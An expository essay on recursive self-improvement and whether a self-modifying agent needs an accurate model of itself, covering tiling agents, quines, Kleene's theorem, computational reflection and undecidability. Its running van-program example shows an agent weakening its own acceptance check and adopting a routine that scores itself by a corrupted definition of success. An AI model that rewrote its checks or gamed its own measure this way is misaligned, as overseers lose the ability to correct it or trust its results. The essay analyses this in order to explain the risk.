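# Reflective Self-Improvement and the Need for an Accurate Self-Model

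## What it means for an agent to improve itself

In reflective self-improvement, an agent makes itself better by reasoning about how it works. In decision theory and computer science, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program or a person. A reflective agent also has some account of its own workings that it can use to judge what would follow if part of it were different. The theory of such agents draws on mathematical logic as much as on computer science, and most of it concerns idealised machines that nobody has built.

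The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined bringing a machine up to the level of "the baby Newton", teaching it how it was constructed, and then asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that outdid every human at all such tasks would also design better machines. Those machines could do the same, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

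### Three levels of self-change

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) sorted programs that change themselves into three levels. The lowest is self-modification, in which a program alters its code without becoming more capable. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their instructions with each copy so that scanners will not recognise them, but the underlying algorithm stays the same. The next level is self-improvement, in which the program gets better at something. A genetic algorithm does this by scoring a population of candidate settings against a fitness measure and breeding the next population from the best ones. The settings improve, but the breeding procedure remains the one the programmer wrote. In recursive self-improvement, each new version must also be better at producing the next version.

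In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example of the top level. The nearest case in his survey is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent (these figures are illustrative), and after a few more passes the gains stop. The compiler then works faster but has no new methods for speeding programs up. Yampolskiy also doesn't count a system that buys more memory of a kind it already has, because it would have to design a better kind.

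People have since used the term more loosely. Willison (2026), a software developer's weblog, describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping to train their successors, which includes laboratories where people still make many of the decisions. Yampolskiy classed the work of such mixed teams separately, as "indirect" recursive improvement. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, uses "recursive" to describe a system whose outputs come back to it as inputs. Yampolskiy's sense is the useful one for asking whether an agent can rely on its own changes, because it includes changes to the mechanism that makes them.

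Improvement requires a measure of what counts as better. In Schaul's account, an outside observer assesses the agent's performance, while the agent learns from an internal stand-in for that assessment, such as a reward signal. Without any feedback, the agent is only modifying itself, and even with feedback, the stand-in can differ from what the observer cares about. Yampolskiy worries that in general-purpose software, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is an improvement.

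### A program that may replace its own planner

Suppose that a program runs a delivery van. Each morning it reads the list of parcels and a traffic report, and its planning routine, P, picks a route. At night the program has a few idle hours, in which it may write another planning routine, Q, and replace P with it. P also decides which ideas for a new routine the program tries during those hours, and for how long. A better planning routine would therefore be better at finding new planning routines, so recursive improvement is possible but not guaranteed.

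A policy is a complete specification of what an agent does in every situation it could meet. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write it as a function π from observations to actions, which one can picture as a table with a row for each possible observation. They count memory as part of the observation, and this clears up a common puzzle, namely whether an agent that learns anything has already modified itself. When the van program stores the fact that Mill Lane is closed, its policy stays the same, since the table already had a row for mornings on which its memory contains that fact. Installing Q changes what stands in the rows. (For a system whose learning alters the parameters that fix all its behaviour, the line is harder to draw, and such changes count as self-modification if the agent makes them itself.)

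Utility is a number that says how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard; for the van program, let it be the number of parcels delivered by six o'clock. The expected utility of an action a is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes x, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σₓ p(x | a) · u(x)

Saying that an agent prefers one action to another means only that the first has the higher expected utility. Suppose P delivers 40 parcels every day. Q finds better routes and can deliver 46, but on any morning there is a 10 per cent chance that it fails to finish its calculation and the van stays in the garage. Installing Q has an expected utility of 0.9 × 46 + 0.1 × 0 = 41.4 parcels a day, against 40 for keeping P, so an agent that maximises expected utility installs Q. If the chance of failure were 15 per cent, Q's expected utility would drop to 39.1 and the agent would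 keep P. The break-even point is about 13 per cent.

So the decision depends on a probability about the program itself or a future version of it. To estimate that probability, the program needs a self-model, a representation of its own workings that it can use to predict what it, or a changed version of it, would do. An unread copy of its source code is a representation but does not yet give the program any predictions. Marvin Minsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, wrote as early as 1966 of a machine that improves "both itself and its model of itself". The further claim that lasting improvement requires an accurate self-model needs its own argument.

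The gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change. In the van program, the gate compares two expected utilities. Another gate might run Q on the records of a hundred past mornings and count the parcels, or accept Q only if given a mathematical proof that Q does at least as well as P.

### Rewriting oneself as handing over to a successor

An agent doesn't need a special command to modify itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the observation that an agent can in principle alter its own workings if it is part of the environment it acts on and has versatile actuators such as arms and fingers. A robot could do this with a soldering iron, for example.

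Most of the theory, however, is about an agent that builds another agent, which is similar to an agent that edits itself. The van program could overwrite P with Q in its own code, or it could write a new program that contains Q, start it, and shut itself down. Either way, from the next morning on, the same code receives the same lists and picks the same routes, so a utility that counts parcels has the same value. In both cases, the old code last influences the world when it decides what the new code will be. Whatever exists afterwards, whether an edited self or a new machine, is called the successor.

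Yampolskiy reaches this view by considering an agent that goes through many rounds of recursive improvement. Most of its original source code will disappear, and it becomes unclear what "self" refers to. He proposes to avoid this problem by describing such a system as one that tries to create a different system, better at achieving the same goals. Demski and his co-authors use a smaller unit, the agent-moment, which is an agent at the instant of a single decision. An agent that lasts through time is a collection of agent-moments. Relative to a stated set of possible modifications, one agent-moment trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it has the opportunity. The two need not belong to the same agent, so the definition covers both people who must decide whether to trust an AI system and an AI system that looks ahead to its own next version.

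The equivalence depends on what the agent's utility refers to. If the van program's utility counted only parcels that this particular copy had planned, then starting a new program and shutting down would be a bad choice, however good the new program was. Good remarked similarly in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one. He thought one could avoid this by letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. There is also a practical difference, since a program that keeps running alongside its successor can watch it and perhaps stop it, whereas one that has overwritten itself can't correct anything. Talk of handing over assumes the second case.

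### What it means to prove something about a successor

In that situation, a gate that is usually right may not be good enough. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), a draft that set much of the later agenda, approaches self-modification through mathematical proof because small risks add up over many changes. If each accepted change carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand changes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Testing on sample problems leaves some of this risk, but a proof removes it if its starting assumptions are true. The argument applies only to changes that could damage the parts of the code that represent the agent's goals, and the draft was announced as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work".

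Proof here has an exact meaning. A formal theory T consists of a language with a strict grammar, a list of axioms, which are the sentences T starts from, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof in T is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier lines, and "provable in T" means that some such list ends with the sentence in question. Take a theory of arithmetic that writes S(n) for the number after n and has the axioms x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). With 1 short for S(0) and 2 for S(S(0)), one line gives 1 + 1 = 2:

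S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0))

A machine can check each step without understanding numbers. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, but not every theory is sound, and even a sound one can leave truths unproved. Arithmetic can also express statements about programs, because a program's text is a string of symbols and any such string can be encoded as a number. "Q finishes within a million steps on every list of up to sixty addresses" thus becomes a sentence that T may or may not prove. Suppose the van program found a proof of it. If T is sound and the hardware works correctly, the 10 per cent chance of failure in the calculation above would then fall to zero for lists of that length, on any computer fast enough to run a million steps before the van leaves.

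### Capability and goals

Before any change, the agent has to find out whether the successor will be more capable and whether it will still serve the present agent's goals. Suppose the van program writes a routine R that plans faster than P and searches more routes, but pursues a slightly different goal. R counts a parcel as delivered once the scanner has read its label at the customer's gate, so its routes never have the driver wait for someone to open the door.

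An agent with perfect foresight could evaluate R's abilities and its goal in a single calculation. It would work out how many parcels would reach their owners under R, by the agent's own present count, and R would come out worse. The two are kept apart because the evidence for them differs. Tests reveal speed and search depth, but they may miss a changed goal if somebody happened to be at home on every test morning.

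The two also conflict. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, point out that an agent able to predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent must therefore reason about the successor abstractly, which they call the Vingean principle. If P could work out every route Q would choose, and as quickly, the van would gain nothing from Q. But if Q is better than P, P cannot check Q's goals by going through its routes one at a time, and the greater Q's advantage, the less such checking can cover.

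An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, when it is free to rewrite itself in that respect, it prefers not to. The Alignment Forum's short reference entry *reflective stability* gives the example of an agent that only wants paperclips. It will build only successors that want paperclips, so its goal is stable. The entry contrasts this agent with a satisficer, which is content with any plan whose expected utility meets a fixed threshold. Satisficing is not reflectively stable. If the van program were a satisficer with a threshold of 30 parcels, it would approve a successor that is also content with 30, but it would just as readily approve one that maximises deliveries, because the maximiser's expected deliveries also meet the threshold. The Alignment Forum calls the satisficer reflectively consistent, a weaker property, because it can approve a successor like itself but would not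 insist on one.

Reflective stability concerns what one agent prefers. The corresponding notion for a series of successors is tiling, in which a property persists down the chain because each agent approves of it in the next. Demski and his co-authors explain the term as an image of a pattern that repeats through time as tiles repeat across a plane. Soares (2014) writes in *Tiling agents in causal graphs* that an agent tiles if it licenses the construction of successors similar to itself, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff count goals as part of that similarity. An agent that prefers to keep its goals can still fail to tile if it misjudges the successor it is about to install.

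Demski and colleagues warn that a desirable property will not usually tile alone, because whatever the argument for its survival relies on must survive as well. A cruder van program might have a gate that checks only that new code is faster and that it leaves the definition of "delivered" unchanged. On Monday the program proposes a new gate, which is faster because it checks only speed. This leaves the definition unchanged, so the old gate accepts it. When the program proposes R on Tuesday, the new gate does not check whether R changes the definition.

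## The argument that lasting self-improvement needs an accurate self-model

The crude van program gave up its own safeguard on Monday because it never worked out what the new gate would let through on Tuesday. It had the full text of both gates but no prediction of its own later behaviour. The argument for self-models generalises from cases like this one. It has four premises:

1. Most changes to a complex working system do harm unless someone chose them with an understanding of how the system works.
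2. To keep improving, an agent must therefore pick out the few good changes, and for that it must predict their effects.
3. The effects of a change depend on how the agent works now.
4. If the improvement is recursive, later changes also alter the parts of the agent that propose and judge changes.

If the first three premises are true, an agent that keeps improving needs a self-model that is accurate about whatever parts a change touches. The fourth premise explains why a model that was accurate at the start is not enough. After many rounds most of the original code is gone, as Yampolskiy observed, so a model of that code no longer describes the agent. An error can also get into the gate, and the agent then loses the part that would have caught the next error.

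The premises are not equally secure. The first looks safe as a rule of thumb, since deleting a random line from the van's planner P would probably leave the van in the garage. The third is hard to dispute, because storing old results speeds up a planner only if it repeats calculations. The argument depends mostly on the second, which leaves out the option of making a change and seeing what happens.

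### Seed AI and metacognition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote the draft on tiling agents, says he invented the term "seed AI". In the mailing-list post *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) described a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite the code and its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to do so again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build better hardware quickly. He added, without deriving it, that this takes self-awareness in the sense of "reflexive self-modeling", which he distinguished from conscious experience. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, credit his texts of 2001 and 2007 with the strict sense of recursive self-improvement that Yampolskiy also uses.

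Yudkowsky (2006) comes closer to an argument in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, where he defended a distinction he had drawn four years earlier. In a weakly self-improving process, a roughly constant improver works on a growing stock of material, as human brains have worked on human culture, while in a strongly self-improving one, the gains make the improver itself more intelligent. He pointed out that people can do little of the strong kind, because nobody can think their neurons into running at 200 megahertz instead of 200 hertz. By then he was more cautious, claiming only that it should be possible to build some minds that improve themselves strongly.

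This is a reason to want access to one's own lowest levels, but an agent can have that access without understanding them. The same post has a better argument for accuracy. Early AI researchers coded what they knew about how to be a scientist, but the resulting programs were not scientists. According to Yudkowsky, they had described the levers they could notice themselves pulling and left out the enormous machine that the levers control. An agent whose self-model had the same gap might adjust its levers sensibly, but it would misjudge any change to the machine.

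Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, apply the argument to agents built on large language models. Metacognition is a psychological term for thinking about one's own thinking, and here it means a process that oversees how an agent learns. Their framework has three components. Metacognitive knowledge covers what the agent can do, what a task demands and which ways of learning are available. Metacognitive planning uses this knowledge to decide what to learn next and how. Metacognitive evaluation checks whether the learning worked, so that the agent can revise its plans. The self-model is part of metacognitive knowledge, and the quality of that knowledge limits how well the agent can plan and evaluate its learning.

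In most current systems, people do this work for the agent by writing a fixed learning loop. Liu and van der Schaar expect such loops to fail when the agent meets tasks the loop wasn't designed for, or when the agent outgrows it. For example, retraining a model on its own successful reasoning works when its answers can be checked, but may not help with learning fine motor skills. An agent that grades its own answers may outgrow its loop by becoming better at producing answers than at judging them. Liu and van der Schaar also warn that an agent that oversees its own learning is not guaranteed to remain good enough at it as the agent changes, which is the fourth premise.

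Their evidence comes from comparing existing agents. STaR, a method from 2022, has a language model attempt problems with known answers, then trains it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. It does not track what the model can do. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, stores its skills as short programs, tracks which ones it has, and chooses its next task accordingly. It outperformed baselines that took their direction from outside, including one that followed an expert-designed curriculum.

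That result supports having an agent use a record of its own skills to choose what to practise. It is weaker evidence that the record must be accurate. Testing that would require giving Voyager a false list of its skills and measuring how much worse it did. Voyager also never changes how it learns, and STaR makes progress with no self-model at all. Liu and van der Schaar write that their hypothesis still needs rigorous study.

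### Von Neumann's threshold

Zhang and colleagues look for a necessary condition for lasting self-improvement that they can prove. They start from a puzzle that the mathematician John von Neumann took up in the late 1940s. Machines normally make things simpler than themselves, whereas living things produce offspring as complex as themselves and, over many generations, more complex descendants. Von Neumann used "complication" to mean, loosely, a machine's potential to do things. He thought that a machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts could build only simpler machines, while one with more parts than that could build machines as complex as itself or more complex.

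His design for a machine above the threshold has a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates a blueprint without interpreting it, a controller that runs the other two, and a tape that holds a blueprint of all three. The copier first duplicates the tape. The constructor then builds a new machine by following one copy, and the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine, which can then repeat the process.

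Zhang and colleagues replace the constructor with a simulator. Their program obtains its own text, simulates itself for at most T steps, scores what it observes and writes out a changed version. Kleene's recursion theorem, a result of computability theory, guarantees that such a program exists. They call this self-simulation introspection and propose it as the threshold for self-improvement. They claim informally that below some level of self-modelling, an AI system accumulates errors and its performance stalls or falls, while at or above that level, each round brings a real gain.

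The formal version, the *introspection threshold conjecture*, is weaker. It holds that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if the unit it starts from has this introspective architecture. It does not mention improvement, and Zhang and colleagues add that rising performance also depends on other things, such as how the program scores itself.

The analogy with von Neumann's machine is weak in one respect, because the machine copies and follows its blueprint but never uses it to predict anything. Its descendants become more complex through random changes in the part of the tape that describes some extra component. The offspring inherit these changes, which are occasionally useful. A self-description gets the machine over the threshold, but the improvement afterwards comes from blind variation, which is nearly the opposite of how an agent improves by foresight.

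### What Theorem A2 proves

The part of the conjecture that Zhang and colleagues prove is their Theorem A2. It concerns a finite program able to make any edit to itself. For every region of its text and every new content, the program can write that content there, leave the rest as it was, and keep the same ability afterwards. The theorem has two hypotheses:

- Nothing outside the program supplies it with its own code.
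- The program computes each edit itself, from its current text and any inputs it receives.

Such a program must therefore contain a body that does the work, a stored description of the whole body, and an interpreter that can expand the description.

The proof uses the edit that changes nothing. To make this edit, the program must produce an identical successor, so it must be able to write out its entire text. It must therefore hold a description of itself in coded form and expand it when needed, because a finite text cannot contain all of itself as a smaller part, and the program receives no copy from outside. This reasoning depends on the preprint's convention that a program changes itself by writing out a complete successor, which then starts running. A program that edits its own file in place could make the empty edit by doing nothing.

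The van program escapes the theorem more simply. Its source code is a file on a disk, and it examines P by reading that file through the operating system. Because the operating system supplies the code, the first hypothesis fails, as it does for any program that can read its own source files. Zhang and colleagues accept that such a program needs no internal description, but they class it as dependent on outside scaffolding and so not autonomous. One may use the word that way, but needing a file system does not prevent a program from improving itself for as long as the file system works. The theorem also covers only programs that can make every possible edit, and an agent might improve for a long time while rewriting only its planner.

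Even where the theorem applies, the complete description it yields does not guarantee accurate predictions. The van program had the whole text of Q when it put the chance of a failed morning at 10 per cent, yet it could still be unable to predict on which mornings Q would fail to finish. Another theorem in the preprint shows that this gap cannot be closed in general. If some programs reach a given level of performance and others don't, no procedure that always returns an answer can decide correctly, for every possible successor, whether that successor reaches the level. Zhang and colleagues avoid the difficulty by having their program simulate only T steps, but the simulation then misses anything that goes wrong after step T.

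### How accurate the self-model has to be

An agent doesn't need perfect predictions, then, and could not have them. How good they must be depends on how many bad ideas it has to filter out. Some invented figures illustrate this. Suppose that in each round an agent considers 100 changes to itself. Ten would help and add 2 points each to its performance, while the other 90 would cost it 1 point each, and the effects simply add up. Using its self-model, the agent accepts 80 per cent of the good changes and a share f of the bad ones. Its net gain for the round is

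0.8 × 10 × 2 − 90f = 16 − 90f

At f = 10 per cent the agent gains 7 points. The gain falls to zero near f = 17.8 per cent, and at 25 per cent the agent loses 6.5 points. If it accepted all 100 changes without evaluating them, it would lose 70. At the break-even point the agent still rejects more than four in five of the harmful changes, but there are so many that the ones it accepts cancel the gains from the good changes. For the same reason, small improvements in catching harmful changes make a large difference. Starting from f = 10 per cent, the agent would gain another 4 points a round by cutting f to about 5.6 per cent, as much as it would gain by learning to recognise all ten good changes.

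Suppose instead that the agent changes but its self-model does not, so that f rises by one percentage point a round. The first round brings a gain of 7 points and the eighth only 0.7. Round 9, with f at 18 per cent, brings the first loss. The agent has gained about 31 points by then, and if it continues, it will have lost them all by round 17. It may not notice, because it judges its changes by the same outdated model. The steady rise in f is an assumption. If the agent's changes also improved its self-model, f would fall and the gains would grow.

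Zhang and colleagues think that language models already show the effects of self-models that are too coarse. In Self-Refine, a 2023 method they cite, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, but the gains level off after a few rounds. They also cite a 2024 study in which language models without outside feedback failed to correct their own reasoning and often did worse after revising it. These results fit the argument, but improvement can level off for other reasons. As Zhang and colleagues point out, models trained on the output of earlier models degrade because the training data lose variety, and a perfect self-model would not prevent that.

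### Improvement without a self-model

The main objection to the argument is that much improvement happens without a self-model. Evolution produced eyes and brains, although genomes contain no predictions of how mutations will affect the organism. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, also works without the network having any knowledge of itself. It repeatedly measures the network's error on examples, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce that error, and makes those changes.

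Schaul lists three conditions under which a closed system can keep improving: informative feedback that agrees with an outside observer's aims, experience that covers everything the observer cares about, and enough memory and computing power. He does not include a self-model. As an example, he imagines a system that writes mathematical proofs, submits them to a proof checker and stores useful intermediate results. Given enough time, it might prove theorems far beyond its starting point.

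Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*, made a related argument to Yudkowsky in the 2006 exchange. He suggested that the top level of an intelligent system may contain very little knowledge. It could be a fixed piece of code that tests the modules below it and keeps those that do well on a simple score, while all the growth in intelligence happens at lower levels. Yudkowsky replied that this hardly affects recursive self-improvement, since an agent can apply its whole intelligence to itself, whichever level that intelligence is in. That seems right, but Baum's loop remains a way to improve without a self-model.

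The objection holds for the invented figures. An agent with no self-model could try each of the 100 changes, measure the effect without error, and undo the harmful ones. It would keep all ten good changes, worth 20 points, and lose points only through the trials. If each trial uses up 0.1 points, the agent ends the round 10 points up, compared with the 7 it gained by prediction alone. A self-model can still reduce the number of trials. At f = 10 per cent the model accepts 17 changes, eight good and nine bad, and an agent that tries only those ends up with 14.3 points. But if each trial uses up less than about 0.05 points, the agent does better to try everything, because the self-model rejects two good changes.

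So an agent can sometimes choose good changes by trying them, without predicting their effects. In the example, this worked only because each trial used few resources, the agent could undo every change, and it had a correct measure of the result that the change itself did not affect.

Evolution can survive many failed trials because it works on many organisms, and a lethal mutation ends one line of descent while the species goes on. An agent that runs as a single copy can make no further changes after one that stops it from restoring its old code. Random search also needs many more trials when changes help only in combination. Suppose that two edits each do harm alone but help together, and that a random search finds each of them once in a thousand tries. It will find both at once about once in a million tries. It also can't accumulate them one at a time, because it discards each edit that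 arrives alone. An agent that understood the code could make both edits together on purpose.

Gradient descent is a less clear counterexample than evolution because it is hardly blind. The training program uses the network's actual parameters to calculate how each one affects the error. In effect, the program has an exact account of the network that holds for very small steps, although the network itself lacks one.

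The outside measure is the hardest of these conditions for a self-modifying agent to keep. Organisms can't decide what counts as surviving, and a network in ordinary training can't rewrite the error that the training program computes. In Schaul's imagined system, the proof checker provides the outside measure, and he notes that mathematics therefore avoids most of the problem of feedback. He warns that a learner can't correct the feedback it uses to correct its behaviour. Suppose the van program tries routine R for a day and counts deliveries using R's own definition of "delivered". That definition includes every label the scanner has read, so the trial shows an excellent day and the program keeps R. Repeating the trial a hundred times would give the same result, because each trial would use the same definition.

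The argument holds only for changes that are too risky or resource-intensive to try, that the agent cannot undo, or that it cannot judge by a measure the change does not affect. For these changes, the agent's self-model must be accurate about the parts affected, but it can be crude about the rest. For other changes, a self-model only reduces the number of trials, so its value depends on the resources each trial takes. Coding agents that rewrite themselves, keep the old versions and score the new ones on a fixed benchmark can therefore improve substantially while predicting little about the effects of their changes.

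Recursive improvement makes the difficult changes hard to avoid, because sooner or later the agent will propose a new gate or a new way of keeping score. The agent doesn't have to predict the effects of such a change if people keep the backups and the benchmark where it cannot write to them. Zhang and colleagues recommend much the same for safety rules, because a program that can rewrite all of its own text can rewrite any rule in it. The crude van program had no such outside protection on Monday, so only an accurate prediction of what its new gate would accept could have kept R out.

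## How a program can contain and examine its own description

To predict what its new gate would accept, the van program needs a description of itself. It can get a complete one by storing a shorter description and expanding it when needed, a method the proof of Theorem A2 relied on. If the program stored the complete description directly, that description would be part of the program, so it would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end.

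### A program that prints its own text

An instruction in English can already do this:

Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction ends up writing the whole line again. The same words serve once as an order and once as the material to copy. A quine is a computer program that takes no input and prints its own text in this way. Here is one in the language Python, adapted from an example that Zhang and colleagues give:

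```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The first half stores a template under the name c. The template is the program's text with a gap, marked %r, where the template belongs. (Python reads %% inside a template as a single per cent sign.) The second half, print(c % c), fills the gap in c with c itself, adds quotation marks around it, and prints the result. The output is "c = ", followed by the quoted template and "; print(c % c)", which matches the program character for character. The program is 41 characters long and the template only 21, so the program doesn't need to contain a part as long as itself.

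Once the program has put its text together, it can do other things with it besides printing. This version prints the length of its own text, which is 51:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(len(c %% c))'; print(len(c % c))
```

The new operation takes five characters, but the program grew by ten because the same five also had to go into the template. Zhang and colleagues consider such programs fragile because anything added to them must appear in both the working part and the description.

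### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the trick works for any computation. According to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), his proof in essence constructs a self-reproducing program, long before anyone had built a computer. In the form that Zhang and colleagues use, the theorem concerns a procedure f that takes the text of any program, returns the text of a program, and always finishes. For every such f there is a program e with

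φₑ ≃ φ_f(e)

Here φₑ is the function that e computes, and ≃ means that, for every input, the two programs either give the same output or both give none. If f(x) is a program that prints the text x, then e behaves like a program that prints e, so e is a quine.

*Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009) explains that a programmer may write a program as if its full text were already given to it. The theorem guarantees that a program with the specified behaviour exists, but the behaviour may be useless. For example, let f(x) be a program that runs x and swaps its answer, yes for no and no for yes. The theorem still provides a program e that behaves like f(e), so e must give the opposite of its own answer, which is possible only if e never answers.

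### Simulating and rewriting oneself

A simulator takes the text of a program and carries out its instructions one at a time. Let f_T(x) be a program that simulates x for at most T steps and outputs the result. Kleene's theorem implies that some program simulates its own first T steps.

Without the bound, the program would begin by simulating a copy of itself, that copy would begin by simulating another, and none would ever do anything else. Zhang and colleagues give a more formal reason. In their version, the procedure f runs the simulation, so without a bound f would never finish on a program that runs forever, and the theorem requires f to always finish.

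The bound stops the regress, but it also limits how much of its own behavior the program can simulate. Simulating T steps takes at least T steps. Like the original, the simulated copy starts by running a simulation, so it reaches the bound before the part that would use the result. Simulating only the part that does the ordinary work is more useful. The van program could simulate its planner P on last Tuesday's list of parcels and leave out the night-time routine that runs the simulation.

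Zhang and colleagues add an evaluation step V and a modification step M to get a program that rewrites itself. Suppose that each night the van program obtains its own text and simulates P on Tuesday's list for up to a million steps. V scores the run by the number of parcels on the route, or gives it zero if P has not produced a route within those steps. M changes one setting, such as the number of routes P compares, and simulates the changed planner on the same list. If the score is higher, M writes out a new program with the change and the same nightly routine, so the new program can repeat the process the next night.

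The choice of f matters. If f(x) were the improved version of x, the theorem would give a program that behaves exactly like its own improved version, so the improvement wouldn't change its behavior. Taken literally, the formula Zhang and colleagues print has this form. Their explanation in words calls for a different f, where f(x) is a program that, when run, examines x and writes out the improved version.

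The introspection threshold conjecture is based on this construction. Kleene's theorem guarantees only that the program can access its own text, so if V gave longer programs higher scores, the van program might just grow every night.

### Keeping the description connected to the running program

A program's text does not show what the program is currently doing, whether the text comes from Kleene's construction or from a file on a disk. Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, illustrates reflection with the example of falling out of a canoe. To learn from the accident, a person must remember what they were doing just before it, and their conclusions must change how they paddle afterwards.

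The thesis introduced 3-Lisp, a version of the programming language Lisp. A Lisp interpreter is the program that carries out Lisp instructions. Lisp programs have the same form as the data they work on, so one can write this interpreter in Lisp, which gives a working description of the language. But Smith (1984), in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, objected that such descriptions are disconnected from the process they describe. A program could edit the description without changing its own execution.

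Smith therefore required a causal connection in both directions. Maes (1987), in *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection*, defined this as a link through which a change in either a representation or its subject produces a corresponding change in the other. In her example, a program that steers a robot arm stores the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves.

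In 3-Lisp, every program runs as if an interpreter written in 3-Lisp were executing it, with another such interpreter executing that one, and so on up an infinite tower. A program can call a special kind of procedure that runs one level up, as part of the program's own interpreter. This procedure receives the program's current state as ordinary data, including the values of its names and what remains to be done after the present step. The procedure can alter that data, and the program then continues from the altered state. Maes explains that, to avoid running infinitely many interpreters, designers of such languages write a second interpreter in another language and make sure it behaves like the ones in the tower.

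*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) gives an example from Black, a later language in the same tradition. In Lisp, (+ 1 2) means "apply + to 1 and 2" and gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) is normally an error, because 2 is a number, not a procedure. A Black program can edit the rule its interpreter uses to apply things, so that applying a number means multiplying it by the arguments. After that change, (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3.

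Without the connection, a description can stop matching the running program. Suppose the van program loads its planner into memory when it starts on Monday. On Tuesday it writes a faster planner to its source file but does not restart. On Wednesday it reads the file to check whether it can plan an unusually long list in time, and predicts that it can. But it is still running Monday's planner, which is too slow, so the van stays in the garage. The file can also fall behind the program. If the program lowers its assumed driving speed in memory because of snow, the file still contains the old speed.

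The surest way to keep a system's description accurate is to run the system from it, as 3-Lisp does in principle, so that there is only one version. Maes points out that the same description must then be both efficient to run and convenient to reason about, and these aims often conflict. The alternative is a separate set of statements about the system, for example that it must answer within a certain time, but then the interpreter has to find a way to make them true. In 1987 Maes considered it an open question how far anyone could build such a system.

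Reflection also makes programs harder to analyse. In most languages, a programmer can replace a piece of code with another that always gives the same result without affecting the rest of the program. This is no longer safe if other code can inspect the piece. Amin cites a proof by Mitchell Wand that, in one such setting, only replacements that merely rename variables are always safe. She proposes requiring a proof with every modification.

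### What a program cannot work out about itself

Even a perfectly connected description is accurate only about the program's state, and Smith notes that in 3-Lisp it describes the state a moment earlier. To improve itself, an agent also needs to know what it will do later. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever finish, which is known as the halting problem. Self-description makes the proof short. Suppose that a procedure H always gave the right answer. One could then write a program C that obtains its own text, passes it to H, and then runs forever if H predicts that C will finish, or stops if H predicts that C will run forever. H is wrong about C in both cases, so H cannot exist.

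Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every question about what programs compute, except questions that have the same answer for all programs. For example, no procedure can always determine whether a route planner will ever return a route that misses an address. For any program p, one can build a planner that first runs p and then returns a route with an address missing. This planner returns a bad route exactly when p finishes, so a procedure that could always detect bad routes would solve the halting problem. The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "print".

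Real agents have deadlines, which remove the halting problem, since one can run a program until the deadline and see whether it has answered. The remaining difficulty is how long the prediction takes. Simulating a decision step by step takes at least as many steps as making it, so an agent cannot get its own answer early by fully simulating itself on the same computer.

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argues that no other general method avoids the problem. He adapts a 1965 proof by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. In the proof, every decision-making program has T steps to answer yes or no, and silence counts as no. Each program and each problem has a number. If a predictor could work out within T steps what any program answers to any problem, one could build a contrary program that takes problem k, predicts program k's answer, and gives the opposite. Reversing an answer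 takes almost no time, so the contrary program also meets the deadline and has a number of its own, say 57. On problem 57, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So any general predictor must sometimes take longer than T steps.

Lloyd concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". This is true of complete simulations, but particular decisions can sometimes be predicted without one. In Lloyd's own example, he would study the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant for a long time and then always order the same dish, as his wife knew he would.

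Other predictions fail no matter how much time the predictor has, because the agent reacts to them. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) describes an agent that responds to a prediction about itself by falsifying it. For example, a van routine could run a predictor on its own text, then take the coast road if the prediction is the hill road, and the hill road if the prediction is anything else. The predictor must either be wrong about this routine or never return an answer.

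The routine can do this only because it has access to the prediction. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that such arguments do not stop Alice from predicting Bob if she has a little more computing power than he does. She can seal her prediction in an envelope for Bob to open after he has acted. But a self-improving agent is weaker than the successor it tries to predict.

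### Self-models that are still possible

These impossibility results apply to predictors that must work for every program or every decision. An agent may need much less. Lloyd mentions operating systems, which have to allocate memory and processor time to themselves as well as to other programs. To do this, an operating system needs a record of how much of each it uses, but it doesn't need to predict its next decision.

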